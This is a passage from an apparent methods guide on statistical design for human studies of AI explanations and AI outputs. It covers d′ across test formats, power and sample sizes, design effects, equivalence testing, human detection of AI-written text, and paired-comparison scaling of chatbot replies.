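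### Split groups

In explanation studies, converted scores can also disagree, even without noise, because an explanation helps some participants more than others. Suppose an explanation gives half of the participants a d′ of 2 and leaves the other half at 0. As a group, they will get 71% right in 2-AFC, which converts to a d′ of 0.79, and 47% right in a triangle test, which converts to 1.3. Each participant's sensitivity is the same in both tasks, and the true average is 1.

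The two errors go in opposite directions because the psychometric functions have different shapes. In 2-AFC, each further step in d′ adds less to the score than the one before, so the group's score gives too little weight to the people with a d′ of 2. In the triangle test, the first steps add almost nothing and later ones add more, so the same people get too much weight. Converting each person's score to d′ before averaging avoids the problem in principle, but a triangle test then needs many answers from each person, since anyone who scores below a third gets a d′ of 0 and the average comes out too high.

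### Passages instead of samples

Reading forum messages doesn't cause the sensory adaptation that tasting does. Readers can also look back at a message, whereas Frijters's participants could smell each strip only once. If all the messages are short and stay on the screen, the number of items should matter less for readers than for tasters.

Long texts can lower d′ when the task requires people to compare several passages. Someone who compares five passages of 200 words has to read 1,000 words for a single answer, and will remember the first passage only roughly by the end of the last. If this adds as much noise as there already was, the variance of the impressions doubles, so a d′ of 1 falls to 0.71 and the expected score in a triangle test falls from 42% to 38%. The conversion doesn't correct for the added noise, so it gives a d′ of 0.71. Researchers who compare this with a d′ of 1 from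 a yes-no study, where people read one passage at a time, may conclude that the explanation in the yes-no study was better when the only difference was the amount of reading.

The memory burden may also differ between groups within one study. A participant who has read "The model flags threats aimed at a person" only needs to remember whether each passage threatens somebody, while a participant without the explanation doesn't know what will matter and has to remember much more. In an oddity task with long passages, some of the gain from the explanation could therefore come from having less to remember. That is a real benefit, but it would shrink or disappear if people judged the passages one at a time.

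The size of these effects is unknown, because no study of AI explanations seems to have tested the same items in several formats and compared the d′ values. The study of bird classifiers by Kim and colleagues comes closest. With GradCAM heat maps, people's d′ was 0.15 for single predictions, while their score in the four-way choice, when the model was right, converts to a d′ of about 1.5. This tenfold difference is only weak evidence about the effect of format, because the signal and the noise changed too.

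Researchers could easily compare the formats by giving everyone the same explanation, drawing all the items from one set of messages, and assigning people at random to a yes-no task, 2-AFC or a triangle test. If the average participant has a d′ of 1 and the group isn't split, the scores should be near 69%, 76% and 42%. Repeating the experiment with messages of 20 words and of 200 would show how the extra reading affects scores. Until someone does this, the safest way to compare two explanations is to have both groups answer the same question about the same number of items of the same length.

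## How many trials and people each format needs

Some guessers score well by luck, so researchers usually call a score better than guessing only if guessers would reach it no more than 5% of the time. For 20 two-way choices, the lowest such score is 15, because about 6% of guessers get 14 or more right and about 2% get 15 or more.

This is an exact binomial test. Researchers calculate the probability that a guesser gets at least the observed score and compare it with 5%. Very short tests have no pass mark. With four two-way choices, even a perfect score isn't enough, because a guesser gets everything right 6% of the time.

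### Beating the guessing rate

A pass mark also fails some people who know something. Christensen calculates that a participant who is right 75% of the time in the long run has only a 62% chance of getting 15 or more out of 20. The test's power to detect this participant's ability is therefore 62%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and can estimate how many trials they need with this formula:

n = {[1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)}²

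Here p₀ is the guessing rate and p₁ is the share correct at the d′ researchers want to detect. The pass mark uses z(95%) = 1.645, and the power uses z(80%) = 0.842. In 2-AFC, a d′ of 1 gives 76% correct, so the sum in square brackets is 0.822 + 0.359 = 1.18. Dividing by p₁ − p₀ = 0.26 and squaring gives 20.6, which rounds up to 21 trials.

The table gives the results for a d′ of 1 in each format. The last column counts the messages a participant must read, because a trial with three messages takes longer than a trial with one.

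| Format | Trials | Messages to read |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point rating | about 30 | about 30 |
| Yes-no, without response bias | 40 | 40 |
| 2-AFC | 21 | 42 |
| 3-AFC | 16 | 48 |
| Tetrad, sorting into pairs | 56 | 224 |
| Triangle | 198 | 594 |
| Duo-trio | 226 | 678 |

If each message takes five seconds to read, 2-AFC takes three and a half minutes and the triangle test takes about 50 minutes. Yes-no questions need about as much reading as 2-AFC, since two messages judged separately provide about as much information as two judged together. Response bias makes yes-no questions less efficient. A participant with the same d′ who says yes to 90% of flagged messages and 61% of unflagged ones would have to judge about 53 messages instead of 40.

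The tetrad test is worth considering for researchers who can't name the difference they are testing, because it needs much less reading than the triangle test. Bi and Kuesten (2020) developed versions of the triangle and duo-trio tests that use pairs of samples and are about as powerful as the tetrad test (*Review and development of Thurstonian models for the triangle and duo‐trio methods*).

### When more trials mean less power

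The formula replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve, so it is slightly inaccurate. For a triangle test with a d′ of 0.9, it gives 291 trials, while the exact test needs 297. Christensen sees no reason to use the approximation for a final plan, since software can do the exact calculation.

In the exact calculation, adding trials can lower the power, because the pass mark has to be a whole number. Rounding up from 297 trials to 300 raises the pass mark from 113 right answers to 115 and lowers the power from 80.2% to 77.4%. Participants with a d′ of 0.9 get only about 1.2 more right answers from the three extra trials, fewer than the two more they need. The benefit is that guessers are slightly less likely to pass.

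Power therefore rises in a zigzag as trials are added. It stays above 80% only from 318 trials onward, so 318 is a safer target when researchers can't control exactly how many answers they will collect.

### Comparing two explanations

Even a study of one explanation has to compare d′ with and without that explanation, so the goal is rarely to beat the guessing rate. The number of trials needed therefore depends on how precisely each format measures d′.

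The precision of a d′ estimate depends on the slope of the psychometric function, which is how fast the share correct rises as d′ increases. The standard error of d′ is the standard error of the share correct divided by this slope, so an error of one percentage point in the share correct produces a larger error in d′ where the curve is flatter.

Suppose one explanation gives people a d′ of 1.0 and another gives them 1.29. To compare them with the same number of trials in each group, researchers need:

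trials per group = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (V₁ + V₂) ÷ (difference in d′)²

V is the variance of d′ from a single trial, p(1 − p) ÷ slope², where p is the share of correct answers. In 2-AFC, V is 3.78 for the first explanation and 4.28 for the second, so each group needs about 590 trials. In the triangle test, V is 10.0 and 7.6, so each group needs about 1,290. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* provides the variances at a d′ near 1 for most of the formats in the next table. The yes-no variance is for a judge without response bias, and the rating variance comes from the earlier example with 250 items of each kind.

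| Format | Variance of d′ with 100 trials | Trials per group | Messages to read per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point rating | 0.048 | about 750 | about 750 |
| Yes-no, without response bias | 0.069 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| 2-AFC | 0.038 | 590 | 1,180 |
| 3-AFC | 0.028 | 420 | 1,270 |
| Tetrad, sorting into pairs | 0.033 | 440 | 1,750 |
| Triangle | 0.099 | 1,290 | 3,880 |
| Duo-trio | 0.114 | 1,450 | 4,350 |

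These figures are for a one-sided test, which can only show that the second explanation is better. Researchers who don't know in advance which explanation is better need a two-sided test, which takes about 27% more trials (750 per group in 2-AFC and 1,640 per group in the triangle test).

The triangle test needs more than nine times as many trials as 2-AFC to show that people beat guessing, but only about twice as many to detect a rise in d′ from 1.0 to 1.29. Its score rises slowly at first, so raising d′ from 0 to 1 adds only 8.5 percentage points, compared with 26 in 2-AFC. By d′ = 1, the triangle curve has become steeper and the 2-AFC curve has begun to level off, so the rise to 1.29 adds 4.9 points in the triangle test and 5.9 in 2-AFC. Most of the remaining disadvantage arises because triangle scores near 45% vary more by chance than 2-AFC scores near 80%.

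At a d′ of 2, a triangle trial is slightly more informative than a 2-AFC trial, because people in 2-AFC are right 92% of the time and have little room to improve. For weak explanations, the triangle test needs far more trials. To tell a d′ of 0.30 from a d′ of 0.59, researchers would need about 480 trials per group in 2-AFC and about 5,400 in the triangle test. A pilot study can show which case applies.

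Detecting a small gain takes many trials in every format. If all answers were independent, a study would need about 7,000 predictions with explanations and 7,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point accuracy gain that Hong and Roth found. It would need fewer if the same people answered the same questions twice, as they did in that study.

### Many answers from one person

All the numbers so far assume independent answers. If 590 trials come from 30 people who answer about 20 questions each, the answers aren't independent, because someone who has understood the explanation will tend to be right on all 20. The study then provides less information than one in which 590 people answer one question each.

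The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, beyond what those answers share with everyone else's in the group. Researchers multiply the number of trials by the design effect.

*Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing* (Linander, 2018) gives an example of how large ρ can be. Fifteen people each completed 12 trials, analyzed as tetrad tests. Their scores were 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 11, where guessers would average 4. The variance of these scores is about 2.3 times what it would be if everyone had the same chance of being right, so the design effect is 2.3 and ρ is about 0.12. The 180 answers give about as much information as 77 independent ones.

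With the same ρ and 20 answers per person, the 2-AFC comparison would need about 1,940 trials from 97 people per group, instead of 590 trials from 30 people. With ten answers per person, it would need about 1,230 trials from 123 people. Even if each person answered thousands of questions, the study would need at least 71 people per group.

ρ depends on what people learned. In Baer and colleagues' study, the spread of scores in the two groups that saw misplaced highlighting implies a ρ of only about 0.01 to 0.02, because hardly anyone had learned to predict the AI. An explanation that helps half of its readers will produce a much larger ρ, so researchers who estimate ρ from a group without explanations may recruit too few people.

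Treating correlated answers from the same person as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. In Colin and colleagues' control experiment with uninformative examples, the interval for ViT-B/32 is 51.3% to 55.9% when the 1,840 answers from 46 people are treated as independent. Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.02 between answers from the same person would widen it to about 50.5% to 56.7%.

### Whether anyone can tell or people can tell on average

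Linander compares two analyses of the 15 people's answers. The simple one pools all 180 and gives a d′ of 0.56, with a standard error of 0.19. The p-value is 0.068, meaning that people who were guessing would do at least this well 6.8% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold.

The other analysis uses a beta-binomial model, in which each person has their own probability of being right. The model estimates the average and spread of these probabilities, and the version used here keeps them all at or above the guessing rate. It gives a d′ of 0.61, with a larger standard error (0.22) but a much smaller p-value (0.0004).

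The p-value is smaller because the model tests whether everyone was guessing and takes the spread of scores into account. A guesser would get 10 or more out of 12 right about once in 1,800 attempts, and two of the 15 people did so. These two almost certainly noticed a difference, but there is much less evidence that people in general did. The average score was 4.67, only one standard error (0.67, calculated from the 15 totals) above the guessing average of 4.

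If two of 15 people in a study work out what a model does from its explanation, the explanation can be understood, but a designer who needs most users to understand it should look for another one. Researchers should decide whether they are asking if anyone can understand the explanation or if most people can before they choose the test.

Pooling everyone's answers is valid for testing whether they all guessed, as long as the position of the right answer is random, because guesses are then independent even when one person makes all of them. It isn't valid for calculating confidence intervals or comparing two explanations. The beta-binomial model can be too conservative in small studies. Linander reports that with 20 people giving two answers each, a test meant to wrongly reject guessing 5% of the time does so only about 1% of the time, so it misses real differences more often than it should.

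### The same messages for everyone

Having too few messages limits a study just as having too few people does. If 200 participants all judge the same 20 messages, the study has 4,000 answers but only 20 messages, and the explanation may happen to help more with those 20 than with others. Giving both groups the same messages makes the difficulty equal, but the measured benefit can still depend on which messages were chosen.

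Suppose the gain in d′ varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 messages, this variation alone gives the average gain a standard error of 0.11, however many people take part. That is large if the gain to be detected is 0.29. With 100 messages, the standard error falls to 0.05. Participants don't need to see all 100, since researchers can give each person a different random selection.

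Mixed models are regressions that account for people and messages together by giving each person and each message its own adjustment. They assume that these adjustments follow bell curves. If researchers build the format's psychometric function into the regression, the results are in units of d′. Linander shows this for an invented set of 160 tetrad tests, using a regression without the personal adjustments. The estimated d′ was 0.66 higher for women than for men and rose by 0.32 with each step in concentration. In a study of explanations, the number of example messages that accompany an explanation could take the place of concentration.

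Researchers also need to recruit extra people to replace those who fail attention checks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people and analysed the answers of 377, each of whom had passed at least four of six practice trials and all four attention checks. Requiring people to pass practice trials can also remove those who didn't understand the explanation, so the practice trials should use material unrelated to the explanation being tested.

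### Many features or many repeats

Studies of a model's internal features have to choose how to spend a fixed number of trials. They can test many features a few times each or a few features many times. For an average over the whole model, many features are better. The variance of that average is:

variance = (variance between features ÷ number of features) + (variance within features ÷ total trials)

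When the total number of trials is fixed, the error from individual answers stays the same, and only testing more features can reduce the error from differences between features. Suppose people's accuracy averages 75% and varies between features with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 800 trials, the standard error of the average is 3.6 points if 20 features are tested 40 times each. It falls to 2.2 points with 80 features tested ten times each, and to 1.5 points with 800 features tested once each.

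Colin and colleagues ran a pilot to check this for the image model DINOv2. They collected judgments on 80 units, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the data to see how much the average varied.

| Simulated study | Standard deviation of the average score |
|---|---|
| 10 units, all their data | 0.0291 |
| 30 units, all their data | 0.0142 |
| 60 units, all their data | 0.0057 |
| All 80 units, one image, one trial | 0.0376 |
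| All 80 units, one image, three trials | 0.0278 |
| All 80 units, ten images, one trial | 0.0083 |

They concluded that the number of features matters more than the number of repeats. Their main study used 1,677 clicking trials per model, spread over 500 to 1,300 features.

The conclusion is right, but the table is weak evidence for it. The simulated studies don't all use the same number of trials, so the table doesn't compare designs that take equal effort. The standard deviation for 60 units is also too low. The first three figures shrink roughly as they would if each sample were drawn from the 80 units without repetition. A sample of 60 would then contain three quarters of the units it is compared with, so it couldn't differ much from them. If the 60 units were drawn from the thousands in the model, the standard deviation would be about 0.013. With all 80 units it would still be about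 0.011, and more repeats on the same units couldn't reduce that. The case for using more features is therefore stronger than it looks from the table.

The advantage shrinks if people need a long time to study each new feature, because a second question about a familiar one then takes much less time. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about an individual feature must ask repeated questions about it. A feature with a d′ of 1 needs 21 trials in 2-AFC, and Paulo and Belrose's 10 to 20 intruder trials per feature were too few to sort individual features reliably.

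### Getting more from each rating

Researchers can also save money by choosing which items people judge. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, did this to check descriptions of neurons in image models. Online workers saw a description and 15 images, and selected the images that matched it. A description's score was the correlation, across 50,000 images, between matching the description and activating the neuron. This tests whether descriptions are accurate, not whether people understand the neuron, but the savings are relevant to both kinds of test.

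Having three people label every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Labelling a random sample is cheaper but works badly, because most descriptions fit few images. If "mountain goat" fits one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 will probably contain no goats.

The researchers therefore used a separate image-and-text model, SigLIP, to estimate which images matched each description. They chose images more often if the neuron's activity and SigLIP's estimate suggested that the image would strongly affect the correlation. They then weighted each image to correct for its chance of being chosen. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

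A moderation study that uses equal numbers of flagged and unflagged messages needs no weights to correct for the mix, because researchers calculate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately. But if they deliberately choose difficult messages within each group, d′ applies only to difficult messages unless they add weights.

The second saving came from changing how several workers' answers were combined. The workers were wrong about 23% of the time. If a description fits 5% of the images and two of three workers say that an image matches, a majority vote would count it as a match, but the probability that it is one is only about 15%. This is because mistakes about the many images that don't match outnumber correct answers about the few that do. If all three say yes, the probability is about 66%. Using these probabilities instead of votes, and starting from SigLIP's estimate instead of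 a fixed 5%, reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three.

Together, the two methods lowered the estimated cost of evaluating 1,000 descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimated a much larger saving, from $108,000 to $720. That version tested the methods with real workers on only five neurons and found a worker error rate of 13%, compared with 23% on ten neurons in the later version. A study planned from the first estimate would have collected too few ratings, so a pilot should include enough items and people to measure the error rate well.

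Part of the saving also comes from relying on SigLIP's estimates. The descriptions that scored best came from Linear Explanations, which also uses SigLIP to label images. When SigLIP's estimates were used to interpret the workers' answers, these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.245 for one of the two models, against 0.157 for the runner-up. Without those estimates, the scores were 0.102 and 0.093, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimates may have corrected the workers' mistakes, or they may have raised the scores of descriptions that agreed with SigLIP's own labels.

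The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that the best method depends on the number of ratings per description. With fewer than about 100, SigLIP alone was as accurate as any method that involved people. Combining SigLIP with people worked best from about 100 to 1,000 ratings, and people alone worked best above that. Better raters would also help. When labelling images for the same ten neurons, three of the researchers agreed with one another far more than the workers did (a kappa of 0.77 against 0.40).

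### When a study finds no difference

If a study finds no significant difference between people who saw an explanation and people who didn't, the explanation may have been useless, or the study may have been too small to detect that it helped. To show that an explanation made no important difference, researchers need an equivalence test, also called a similarity test.

To test whether a difference is small enough to ignore, researchers must choose a margin before seeing the results. The margin is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. Rejecting it is evidence that any difference is smaller than the margin.

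*Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* tests whether two d′ values, 2.49 and 2.08, are equivalent within a margin of 1. It uses two one-sided tests, which at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval runs from −0.20 to 1.01. It includes 0, so the two values don't differ significantly, but it extends just past 1, so the test doesn't show that they're equivalent at the 5% level. It does at the 10% level, which the paper uses. Many researchers who report "no effect" in studies of explanations probably have similarly inconclusive results and don't say so.

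A margin of 1 would be far too wide for most of these studies, since an explanation that raised 2-AFC accuracy from 50% to 76% would count as unimportant. With a margin of 0.29, researchers need about 770 trials per group in 2-AFC and 2,040 in the triangle test to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence between two explanations that both give a d′ of exactly 1. Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. Benk and Miller's null result on d′ had a standard error of about 0.12, so it could at best have ruled out differences larger than about 0.20.

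Equivalence is also hard to show when a small difference exists. Christensen considers a duo-trio test with 100 trials, in which researchers want to show that people are right less than 67% of the time. The test succeeds 96% of the time if people are only guessing, but only 38% of the time if they are right 60% of the time, which is still below the limit.

Some industry standards allow researchers to claim similarity if a difference test planned with high power finds no difference. Linander accepts this only when researchers keep to the planned number of trials. In one example, about 49 tetrad trials are enough to test whether d′ is below 1, and both the difference test and a proper similarity test allow a claim of similarity with up to 19 right answers. With 100 trials, the difference test allows the claim only up to 37 right answers, while the similarity test allows it up to 42. Researchers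 who ran 100 trials instead of the planned 49 and got 40 right answers would wrongly conclude from the difference test that they couldn't claim similarity.

Repeated answers from the same people are a bigger problem here than in a test against guessing. When everyone guesses, everyone has the same d′, but people whose d′ is near the margin may differ a great deal. Christensen warns that the ordinary binomial test may then make it too easy to conclude similarity. These tests also concern only the average, so two explanations can pass as equivalent even if one helps every reader a little and the other helps a few readers a great deal.

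## Judging AI outputs: preferences, quality scores and telling AI from human

People also judge AI outputs, for example by saying whether a person or a machine wrote a reply. That question has a right answer, so researchers can measure sensitivity and criterion as before. When people judge which of two replies is better, their answers show only what they prefer, because there is no right answer.

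*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) showed 251 people pairs of opinion pieces and asked which one was "written by a human". The question had no right answer, because both writers in each pair had used the same AI chatbot. One of them had been warned that a detection tool would scan the text, and people chose that writer's text in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. This measures which texts seemed more human to people, not whether they could detect AI. The reported p-value of 0.0002 assumes the choices are independent, but they concern the work of only 21 writers. A few warned writers who happened to sound natural could have produced the result.

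### Identifying AI teammates

In the May 2026 study *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, 786 people worked on a task in online groups of three without knowing that some teammates might be AI. After ten minutes of text chat, they labelled each teammate "AI", "human" or "not sure". They answered "AI" for 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.26).

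People clearly leaned towards not answering "AI". They answered "AI" 29% of the time, although 44% of the teammates were AI, and the criterion c, a measure of response bias, was 0.54. This is understandable, since nobody had mentioned AI before the chat. The paper describes the bias as slight because β, another measure of bias, was 1.065, and 1 means no bias. But β equals e raised to the power d′ × c, so it is always close to 1 when d′ is close to 0, however biased people are.

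The size of the bias also depends on how the "not sure" answers, which made up 16% of the total, are counted. According to the paper's method section, these answers weren't forced into either category, but the reported rates include them in the totals, which has the same effect as counting them as "human". The paper's counts allow two other calculations.

| Treatment of "not sure" | H | F | d′ | c |
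|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as "human" | 31.7% | 27.6% | 0.12 | +0.54 |
| Left out | 37.7% | 33.1% | 0.12 | +0.37 |
| Counted as "AI" | 47.7% | 44.2% | 0.09 | +0.10 |

Sensitivity is near zero in every row, but the criterion varies widely. The most informative approach is to treat "not sure" as the middle of a three-point rating scale. The first and last rows are then two points on one ROC curve, and there is no need to guess what an unsure person would have answered.

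Giving raters a third answer option can change a simple error rate even more. Raters in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* could label a text as a mixture of human and AI writing. Of 30 texts written entirely by people, they labelled 12 as mixtures and 13 as AI. The false-positive rate is 43%, 72% or 83%, depending on whether "mixture" answers count as correct, are left out or count as errors. In all three cases, raters labelled human texts as AI more often than texts written entirely by AI, so d′ was negative, which means they were relying on some misleading cue.

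Participants in the teammate study also rated how human each teammate seemed on a seven-point scale. AI teammates averaged 5.10 and human teammates 5.40, a statistically significant gap of about 0.18 standard deviations. The ratings may have picked up an impression too weak to change many participants' labels, so the study doesn't quite show that they had no ability to tell the difference.

The paper also concludes that the average did not hide a skilled minority, because individual d′ values clustered around zero. But each participant judged only two teammates. With one AI and one human teammate, the log-linear correction allows only three values of d′ (−1.35, 0 and 1.35), so the test could not have identified a skilled individual. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) did find skilled individuals in a different setting. Participants judged 30 human and 30 AI articles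 one at a time, and those who often used language models for writing were highly accurate, while others were near chance.

In groups with one AI, a statistical model based on features such as vocabulary and tone picked out the AI teammate 95% of the time. The chats therefore contained evidence that could identify the AI, and people's low d′ shows that they used little of it.

### One text or two

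Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, tested the same 187 people on telling human from AI writing in two formats. They were right 57% of the time when they judged texts one at a time, with an average d′ of 0.40, and 78% of the time when they picked the human one from two social media comments shown side by side. The two-alternative forced-choice (2-AFC) formula converts that 78% to a d′ of about 1.09.

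The format alone can't explain most of this gap. A d′ of 0.40 predicts 61% correct in a two-way choice, so seeing two items accounts for about four of the 21 percentage points. Side-by-side comparison would help more if people's impressions of the two comments were correlated, but the correlation would have to be about 0.87 to explain the whole gap. The comments were probably easier to tell apart than the texts. Chein and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the same materials in both formats.

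Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, came closer by using the same AI models in both formats. They report that an AI passed when people chatted with one partner but failed when people chatted with an AI and a person at once. But the two-partner test also lasted five minutes instead of two, paid a bonus for a correct answer and screened out inattentive participants. In the one-partner test, the partner was always an AI, so d′ can't be calculated for that test.

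*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) avoided this problem by including human partners in its single-chat design. Interrogators identified GPT-4 46% of the time, but this is only a hit rate. Interrogators who answer "AI" 46% of the time will identify even a perfect imitation 46% of the time. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a result below 50% must mean the experiment was flawed, since a machine can't be more human than a human, but a hit rate below 50% doesn't imply that GPT-4 seemed more human than the human partners.

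The wording of the question can matter in side-by-side tests. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed 3,824 people two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Participants had to pick the AI's answer in half of the trials and the person's in the other half. The reported d′ values omit the division by √2 that two-way choices require, so the table's values include it.

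| Study | Task | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| *Socially fluent AI* | Label one teammate | 0.12 |
| Chein and colleagues | Label one text | 0.40 |
| Chein and colleagues | Pick the human comment of two | 1.09 |
| Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues | Pick GPT-4's answer of two | 0.96 |
| Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues | Pick the human answer, against GPT-4 | 0.78 |
| Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues | Pick GPT-5's answer of two | 0.54 |
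| Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues | Pick the human answer, against GPT-5 | 0.19 |

Picking the AI and picking the human are logically the same task when there is one of each, and the standard model predicts the same d′ for both. With GPT-5, people were nearly three times as sensitive when they looked for the AI as when they looked for the human, perhaps because they had clearer ideas about how an AI writes than about how a person does. They still treated long answers as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5, and they made little use of typos and punctuation, which would have helped.

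### From preferences to a scale

When people choose the better of two replies, researchers can't score the choices as right or wrong, but they can still use them to place the replies on a scale. Thurstone's Case V does this with the 2-AFC formula. Suppose three chatbots, A, B and C, answer the same questions, and raters compare each pair 100 times.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | z | Distance (z × √2) |
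|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 69 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B against C | 60 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| A against C | 76 of 100 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The distances from A to B and from B to C add up to 0.70 + 0.36 = 1.06, but the distance from A to C is 1.00. Small inconsistencies are normal because the wins vary by chance. The simplest way to reconcile them is to give each chatbot the average of its distances from all three, counting its distance from itself as 0. A gets (0 + 0.70 + 1.00) ÷ 3 = 0.57, B gets (−0.70 + 0 + 0.36) ÷ 3 = −0.11, and C gets (−1.00 − 0.36 + 0) ÷ 3 = −0.45. Only the distances between these values matter, so researchers can add 0.45 to each to put C at zero.

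The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each chatbot a positive number called its strength and assumes:

probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Software finds the strengths at which each chatbot's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Setting C's strength to 1 gives 3.23 for A and 1.48 for B. A should then beat B in 3.23 ÷ 4.71 = 69% of comparisons and C in 3.23 ÷ 4.23 = 76%, for a total of 145 wins, which is what A got. Each chatbot's scale value is the natural logarithm of its strength.

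| Chatbot | Wins out of 200 | Thurstone scale | Bradley-Terry strength | Bradley-Terry scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 145 | 1.02 | 3.23 | 1.17 |
| B | 91 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| C | 64 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry scales have almost the same proportions and differ mainly in their units. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes both models as one formula, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two scale values. Thurstone's model turns that difference into a probability with the bell curve, and Bradley and Terry's with the similar logistic curve. Units also vary within the same model. Cattelan leaves out the √2, while Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, define one unit as the distance at which 75% of choices favour the better item.

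If A had beaten C 100 times out of 100, the distance between them would have been infinite. Extreme hit rates cause the same problem for d′. In simulations, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that dropping unanimous pairs made the distances too small, while keeping them without a correction made the distances too large. They recommend a statistical adjustment that favours moderate distances, and advise comparing items similar enough for raters to disagree.

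### What the distance means

A distance of 1.02 between A and C means that raters choose A about 76% of the time. The distance measures how consistently they prefer A. All raters may see a modest advantage in A and sometimes choose C, or 76% may always prefer A while 24% always prefer C. If half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer C, the distance is 0.

The scale also has no natural zero. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Chatbot A could rank first because its answers are the most pleasant to read, even if all three chatbots give false answers. Researchers also cannot combine two preference studies unless at least one item appears in both.

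People can prefer a text and still be wrong about who wrote it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume that a person had written the more readable one. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which readers identified AI poems with 46.6% accuracy and rated them above human poems for rhythm and beauty. As AI writing improves, readers may therefore prefer it more often and find it harder to identify.

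### Choosing between pairs or giving scores

Researchers can instead ask raters to score each reply from 1 to 5 or 1 to 100. Raters use such scales differently, but in a direct comparison these differences cancel out.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by scoring them. Five experts judged each group of 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The experts' rankings agreed more when derived from comparisons than from scores, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings).

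The comparisons took far more work, however. The experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 scores, so each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons for every score it received from the same expert on the same quality. With a five-point scale, many of the 50 paintings must also share a score. The paper reports that comparisons still had an advantage when both methods used the same number of judgments, and this result is better evidence for comparisons than the headline figures.

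Smaller studies also favor comparing over scoring. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people agreed more and worked faster when they compared image captions than when they scored them. The gain is smaller when language models are the judges. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), GPT-5.4 put pairs in the same order as human ratings 70.1% of the time when it compared items and 68.3% when it scored them.

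The main drawback of comparisons is that the number of pairs grows quickly. Comparing every pair of n items takes n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten items and 1,225 for 50. *DISRQAD* (2026), a dataset of enhanced images, used ratings for this reason. It first ran a pilot with 50 images to find the type of rating that best matched people's pairwise choices. Researchers who already know the rough order can compare only neighbours, which takes nine comparisons for ten items. In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, this gave more stable results than comparing every pair when the total number of comparisons was the same.

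Scores also provide information that comparisons can't. Zhao, Lin and colleagues used the paintings on which experts' scores agreed closely as anchors to tie the ranking to the five-point scale. Without these anchors, the average difference between two methods of turning the comparisons into scores rose from 0.16 to 0.28 points.

Averaging over more raters makes scores more reliable. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people score chatbot replies from 1 to 100, either as text or as speech. The reliability of one person's score was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech, where 1 would mean that scores depended only on the reply. The reliability of an average of k raters is:

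reliability of the average = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of one rater. Nine raters raise 0.24 to 0.74, and about 29 would be needed for 0.90.

A reliable average can still include biases that raters share. Broukhim and colleagues found that longer replies got higher scores, especially in text, and that the reply people saw or heard second scored about 2.6 points higher. Randomising the order stops the second effect from favouring one chatbot, but length has to be handled separately because it is a property of the reply itself. The text and speech groups also agreed on the better reply for only 53 of 100 prompts, barely more than chance. Many of the replies had similar scores, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only prompts with a clear winner.

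Allowing ties brings back a criterion, since raters must decide how large a difference has to be before they pick a winner. When Broukhim and colleagues' raters picked a winner, their scores for the two replies differed by an average of 42 points in text and 28 in speech. A higher rate of ties in one condition may therefore mean that raters were more cautious, not that the replies were more similar.

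One common method counts each tie as half a win for each side. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend not offering ties, and their simulations suggest that this method makes the distances between items too small. The effect may be slight when ties are rare. In Cattelan's example, 303 students compared six universities and had no preference in 11% of their answers. Counting these ties as half-wins put the most popular university 0.98 above the least popular, while a model with a separate criterion for "no preference" put it 1.00 above.

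### Preferring an explanation

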